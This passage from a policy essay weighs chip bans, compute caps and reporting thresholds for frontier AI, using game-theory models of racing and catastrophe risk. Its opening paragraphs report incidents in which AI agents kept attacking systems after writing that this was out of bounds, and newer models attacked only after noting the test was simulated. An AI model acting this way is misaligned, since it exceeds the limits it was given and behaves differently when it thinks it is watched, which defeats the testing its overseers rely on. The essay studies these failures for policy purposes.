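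Woodward and Rogoyski go further and treat the OpenAI incident as a failure of containment by people. In their view, the models were told to find a way through a computer system and did so, and their operators did not reliably enforce any limits. They are right that better isolation would have prevented the damage, and Anthropic agrees about its own cases. But poor isolation doesn't explain why agents carried on after writing that an attack was out of bounds. People who worry about loss of control expect to see systems that behave well only when they have no alternative.

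Some evidence suggests that developers' choices affect how dangerous a model is. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably explain the improvement. If so, companies that put less effort into such training will have more dangerous models. The newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they may behave differently when the target is real. Two models from the same company can also differ a lot, so testing a model is more informative than knowing who trained it.

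### How hard alignment is

People disagree about whether to control who gets compute largely because they disagree about how much the danger depends on who trains the model. If a careful developer of superintelligence has a 90% chance of losing control and a careless one has a 95% chance, it hardly matters who goes first, and the sensible aim is to keep anyone from building it. If the chances are 2% and 20%, having the careful developer go first removes nine-tenths of the danger, and a rule that slowed both equally might do harm.

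Nobody can measure these chances, and the incidents don't show how high they are. A pessimist will point out that companies with every reason to prevent such behaviour didn't foresee it in models well short of superintelligence. An optimist will say that the companies found the problem within weeks and had already reduced it in their next models. Anthropic calls alignment "unsettled science" and says that building tests that predict how a model will behave in real use is an open research problem.

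How large a lead must be to be useful depends on how long it takes to make a system safe. American models have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average. If safety takes an extra three months of testing, that lead is more than enough. If it takes the decades that Barnett and Scher think possible, the lead would run out long before the work was done, and the leader would have to choose between stopping and going ahead without knowing that the system was safe.

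### Whether anyone spends a lead on safety

Even a long enough lead helps only if the leader slows down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly to get AGI before others, which includes avoiding rules that would slow one's own developers. A country that races to build a lead must therefore eventually reverse its policy, probably when AGI looks closest.

Supporters of racing tend to see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that this changes if an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm both countries, possibly more than losing the race would. In their model, a country either pauses, which is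 safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

A simplified version shows how the choice works. Let winning safely be worth 1 and losing safely 0, and let a catastrophe cost C. A country that is sure to lose if it pauses does better by racing as long as

0.85 − 0.15 × C > 0

which holds when C is below about 5.7. If the loser would still share in the benefits and get 0.3, the figure drops to 3.7, so a less threatening rival makes pausing more attractive. And if the country puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% instead of 15%, it will race unless it thinks a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good. Governments that think alignment is easy will race, and no one has to be reckless by their own lights for that to happen.

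Roussel and colleagues find that a country far ahead can have good reason to pause, because it will probably win anyway. When two countries are close together, both are most tempted to cut corners. This gives some support to the argument for a lead. But in one of their cases, the leader pauses while the country behind sees its chance and keeps racing, so the danger comes from the country behind. The model assumes two countries that each act as a single player, which may be its least realistic assumption.

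The United States' lead over China is national, but several competing companies decide whether to slow down. Anthropic can't use a seven-month national lead to slow down if OpenAI is a few weeks behind it. OpenAI did delay some of its most advanced training runs after the July incident, and it says it will pace its models' capabilities when safety requires it. In the same announcement, it described preparations for its next model, Astra. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing, which implies that it won't slow down much on its own.

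The American government could make its AI companies slow down together, but the Trump administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, in which case the United States could slow down somewhat now and still be ahead. Export controls can lengthen the American lead, but they give companies no reason to use the extra time for safety.

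## Which dangers would each kind of control prevent?

An American laboratory could still lose control of its own model even if the United States had a longer lead over China, and a criminal could still misuse a model that is already public even if every country obeyed a cap on training compute. This section compares three rules that governments might choose. Under a chip ban, the United States and its allies refuse to sell advanced chips to a rival state and its companies. Under a universal cap, the major powers agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Under a reporting threshold, American developers may exceed 10^26 FLOP but must tell the government and test the model.

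### Five cases

| Case | Chip ban on a rival | Universal cap | Reporting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's military trains a model | Slows it | Stops large runs, if inspectors can enter military sites | Misses it |
| A home laboratory loses control of a model | Misses it | Stops it if the danger needs a run above the cap | Helps only if somebody acts on the report |
| A criminal group adapts published weights | Misses it | Misses weights that are already public | Misses it, unless tests persuade the developer not to publish |
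| A state outside any agreement runs a secret project | Slows it, if the state is on the list | Misses it, unless members find the site | Misses it |
| A government misuses its own model | Misses it | Limits the model's size, if foreigners inspect | Mostly misses it |
| Harmless work that the rule blocks | The rival's civilian developers | Useful models above the cap | Almost none |

A chip ban limits how many chips a country has, but not how many its army gets. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five weeks, so a government that prioritised a military project could still train a very large model. The army would have fewer chips for running that model and training the next one, but the country's hospitals and shops would probably run short of chips before the army did. A cap on compute use would prevent the large training run if foreign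 inspectors could enter military data centres, but it would not affect the small targeting models that armies already use. An American reporting law does not apply to a foreign army.

A ban on selling chips to China would not prevent an American laboratory from losing control of a model. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would work if the dangerous abilities take more compute than that, but it would also block every harmless model above the limit. A reporting threshold at least gets the model tested, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that learning a system is unsafe achieves little if nobody can stop its development or release. California's SB 53 gives officials no power to do so, whereas the FRONTIER Act would.

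Criminals who adapt published weights need very little compute. A fine-tuning run of 10^20 FLOP, a millionth of the cap, takes about three days at 40% utilisation on a single H100, which they could rent. A cap would help only with future models, by stopping developers from training models above the cap that they might then publish. A chip ban might also prevent some releases, since Chinese companies lead in publishing weights, but an American company could still publish a dangerous model. Once weights are public, the only remaining option is defence. Barnett and Scher discuss "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in protective technology, but they doubt that it would be enough against biological weapons.

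A chip ban works best against a secret project in a country outside any agreement, because it can take effect before anybody knows the project exists. But it covers only the listed states, so a friendly country could buy chips openly and use them in secret. A cap binds only its members, and they might not find a hidden site with tens of thousands of H100s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists training spread over many small clusters as a further challenge for inspections. If members fail to find a secret project, the cap would restrict only the countries that obey it.

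Members can also cheat, and cheating becomes more tempting the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it, with both adding chips throughout. If the follower secretly resumes training at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, but if it does so two years later, it needs only 5.7. The leader has to notice and respond within that window, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Once the window falls below 6.9 months, around month 19, deterring cheating costs more than a country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about month 32. These dates are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible and suggests that a cap on training would last longer if governments also limited the supply of chips.

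A chip ban on rivals does not stop a government from misusing its own model, and it may leave that government with fewer foreign competitors to restrain it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lists the undermining of liberal democracy as one of the three main risks of a race to superintelligence, alongside war and loss of control. Under a reporting threshold, the reports go to the government that people have reason to fear, although courts and journalists could use any that it published. Only the universal cap lets outsiders check what the government trains. But those inspectors would be counting FLOP, and a government can spy on its citizens with models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. The cap also gives the government powers to monitor computing, which it could abuse.

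### A simple model

A small calculation can show how the choice between these rules depends on who is dangerous. It uses made-up numbers and is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that developer i has a probability q_i of crossing a dangerous level of capability during some period. If it crosses, it has a probability r_i of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that it does both is q_i × r_i. If the developers are independent of one another, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is the product of their separate chances of not doing so. The total risk is therefore

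1 − Π(1 − q_i × r_i)

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the developers together.

There are three home developers, each with a q of 0.8 and an r of 0.05, and two rival developers, each with a q of 0.6. If the rivals are as careful as the home developers, their r is also 0.05, and the risk without any controls is

1 − 0.96^3 × 0.97^2 ≈ 16.8%

Denial halves the rivals' q, and a cap halves the q of every developer that obeys it. The last column shows the case where the rivals are much more careless (r = 0.30).

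| Policy | Total risk if the rivals' r is 0.05 | Total risk if the rivals' r is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 16.8% | 40.5% |
| Denial | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Cap that only the home side obeys | 11.4% | 36.7% |
| Universal cap | 8.7% | 22.1% |

The universal cap gives the lowest risk in both columns. A country could get the same figures without an agreement by capping its own developers and denying chips to its rivals, provided that denial halved the rivals' q.

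Denial is worse than the one-sided cap when the rivals are careful and better when they are careless. When each developer's risk is small, the total is close to the sum of the separate risks. The home developers contribute 3 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.12. The rivals contribute 2 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.06, if they are careful, and 0.36 if they are careless. Denial halves the rivals' contribution and the one-sided cap halves the home side's, so the better policy is the one that restrains whichever side contributes more. The two are about equal when

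2 × 0.6 × r = 0.12

or when the rivals' r is 0.10. With these numbers, denial beats self-restraint only if a rival that crosses the line is more than twice as likely to cause a catastrophe as a home developer that crosses it. The answer also depends on how many developers each side has. With only one home developer, the break-even point falls to about 0.03, and denial is better even against rivals who are slightly more careful than the home side.

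The universal cap loses much of its advantage if somebody cheats. If one of two careless rivals secretly ignores the cap, the total risk is 29.8%, higher than under denial. If the rivals are careful, cheating by one of them raises the risk only from 8.7% to 10.1%, still well below the 14.2% under denial.

A reporting threshold would mainly lower r, by getting developers to test and protect their models. Because the formula multiplies q by r, a reporting law that halved the home developers' r would reduce the risk exactly as much as the one-sided cap, but that would be a very large effect for a law that requires only reports and tests.

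### What the model leaves out

The model's worst assumption is probably that developers' risks are independent. Developers use similar methods, so if alignment fails for one of them, it may fail for all. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that every developer who crosses the line would cause a catastrophe and a 95% chance that none would. The total risk is then 5% times the chance that at least one developer crosses. That comes to 5.0% without controls, 5.0% under denial and 4.5% under the universal cap. Halving each developer's chance of crossing hardly helps, because somebody will very probably cross anyway, so only a rule that stopped nearly every developer would help much.

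Theft also links developers, because if a home developer crosses the line and a rival steals its model, the rival has crossed it too, however few chips it has. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, while only level 5 would keep out a determined and well-resourced state. Given this link, denial would cut the rivals' q by less than half, and a cap on home developers would also lower the rivals' q.

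Rivals may also adapt when they are denied compute. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research on Chinese companies that "design out" American parts or "design around" the controls. It also cites an argument that scarcity may speed up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use compute more efficiently. Belfield accepted that denial creates these incentives, but judged diversion to be small and an independent supply chain to be years if not decades away. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, which suggests that Belfield underestimated diversion. Huawei's dependence on foreign memory supports Belfield's judgement about the supply chain.

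Rivals denied compute might also skip safety work to catch up. If denial halved their q but doubled their r, it would achieve nothing in the simple model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies such shortcuts using the same formula for total risk, but lets each developer choose how to divide its compute between performance and safety. If one developer gets far cheaper compute than its competitors, it can win easily and still maintain a high level of safety, so the risk falls towards zero. A smaller advantage can raise the risk, in some cases because the developer that is behind skimps on safety. A weak chip ban could therefore be worse than none, although the result may not apply exactly, since a ban makes the rival's compute more expensive without changing the home side's price.

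Jensen and colleagues also find that dearer compute for everyone reduces the risk only under the condition

θ > α/β

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with the compute spent on them, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is small enough, a general tax on compute could make AI less safe, because developers would lose more safety by spending less on it than they would gain from having weaker models.

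A cap that only the home side obeys could make rivals speed up, but it also leaves them less to copy. In Gan's scenario, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, so it slows when the leader stops. Yet some rules that slow the leader late in development raise the world's total risk, because the follower can then catch up when both have very capable systems. In the simple model, careless rivals would cancel the benefit of the one-sided cap if their q rose from 0.6 to just 0.68, while careful rivals could not cancel it even if they were certain to cross. But a close race might make everyone less careful. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

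If denial led the home developers to spend a longer lead on safety and halve their own r to 0.025, the total risk would fall to the same level as under the universal cap. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives reason to doubt that they would. It models three laboratories as they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months when the laboratories compete and 69 months under a common rule. Each laboratory improves its own odds of winning by going faster but bears only part of the added risk. If one slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way.

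The same model suggests audits are a poor substitute for a limit. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's example, racing carries an assumed 75% risk of catastrophe. Making every laboratory spend a quarter of its compute on safety lowers that risk to 53.6%, while a common limit on research lowers it to 4.1%. The size of the gap between the two policies depends heavily on the assumptions, but audits alone leave each company with the same reason to hurry.

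### Whether governments would choose a cap

The simple model takes the policies as given, whereas the game that Roussel and colleagues describe shows when a self-interested state would choose to pause. In its full form, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W and a catastrophe costs C. With a 15% risk from racing, a state that expects its rival to pause will pause too if

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

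It will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B is the boost it gets from racing. One of their main cases is a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with a B of 1.5. The formulas then give these thresholds:

| State's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Pauses if its rival pauses and C is at least | Pauses even if its rival races and C is at least |
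|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 90% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 16.8 |

If the two states are equal, both race when C is below 1.6 and both pause when it is above 8.9. Between those values, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

Denial changes this by widening the gap between the states. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning and C is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses while its rival keeps racing. If C is above 3.7, both pause, without the trust that evenly matched states would need. A large lead can therefore make a mutual pause more stable, but only if the trailing state also thinks a catastrophe would be several times as bad as winning would be good.

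Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result with a simpler game between two equal countries. The first to build AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either of them rushes. A cautious country has a chance x of beating one that rushes. Both countries rush whatever the other does if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

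If c is larger than that, mutual caution is stable, but so is a mutual race.

These models differ from the simple one in who can cause the catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the race ends when somebody wins, so only the winner's safety counts, whereas in the simple model every developer that crosses the line adds to the risk. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers both possibilities. If only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, a mutual pause is stable when a catastrophe is likely enough and bad enough compared with winning, as in the earlier simplified game. If a loser's system can also cause one, a country may do better to pause even when its rival doesn't, because a second system would add to the country's own danger.

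None of this shows a government what its rival is doing. In every game Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country speeds up if it believes its rival will, so even governments that both prefer a cap need a way to check on each other.
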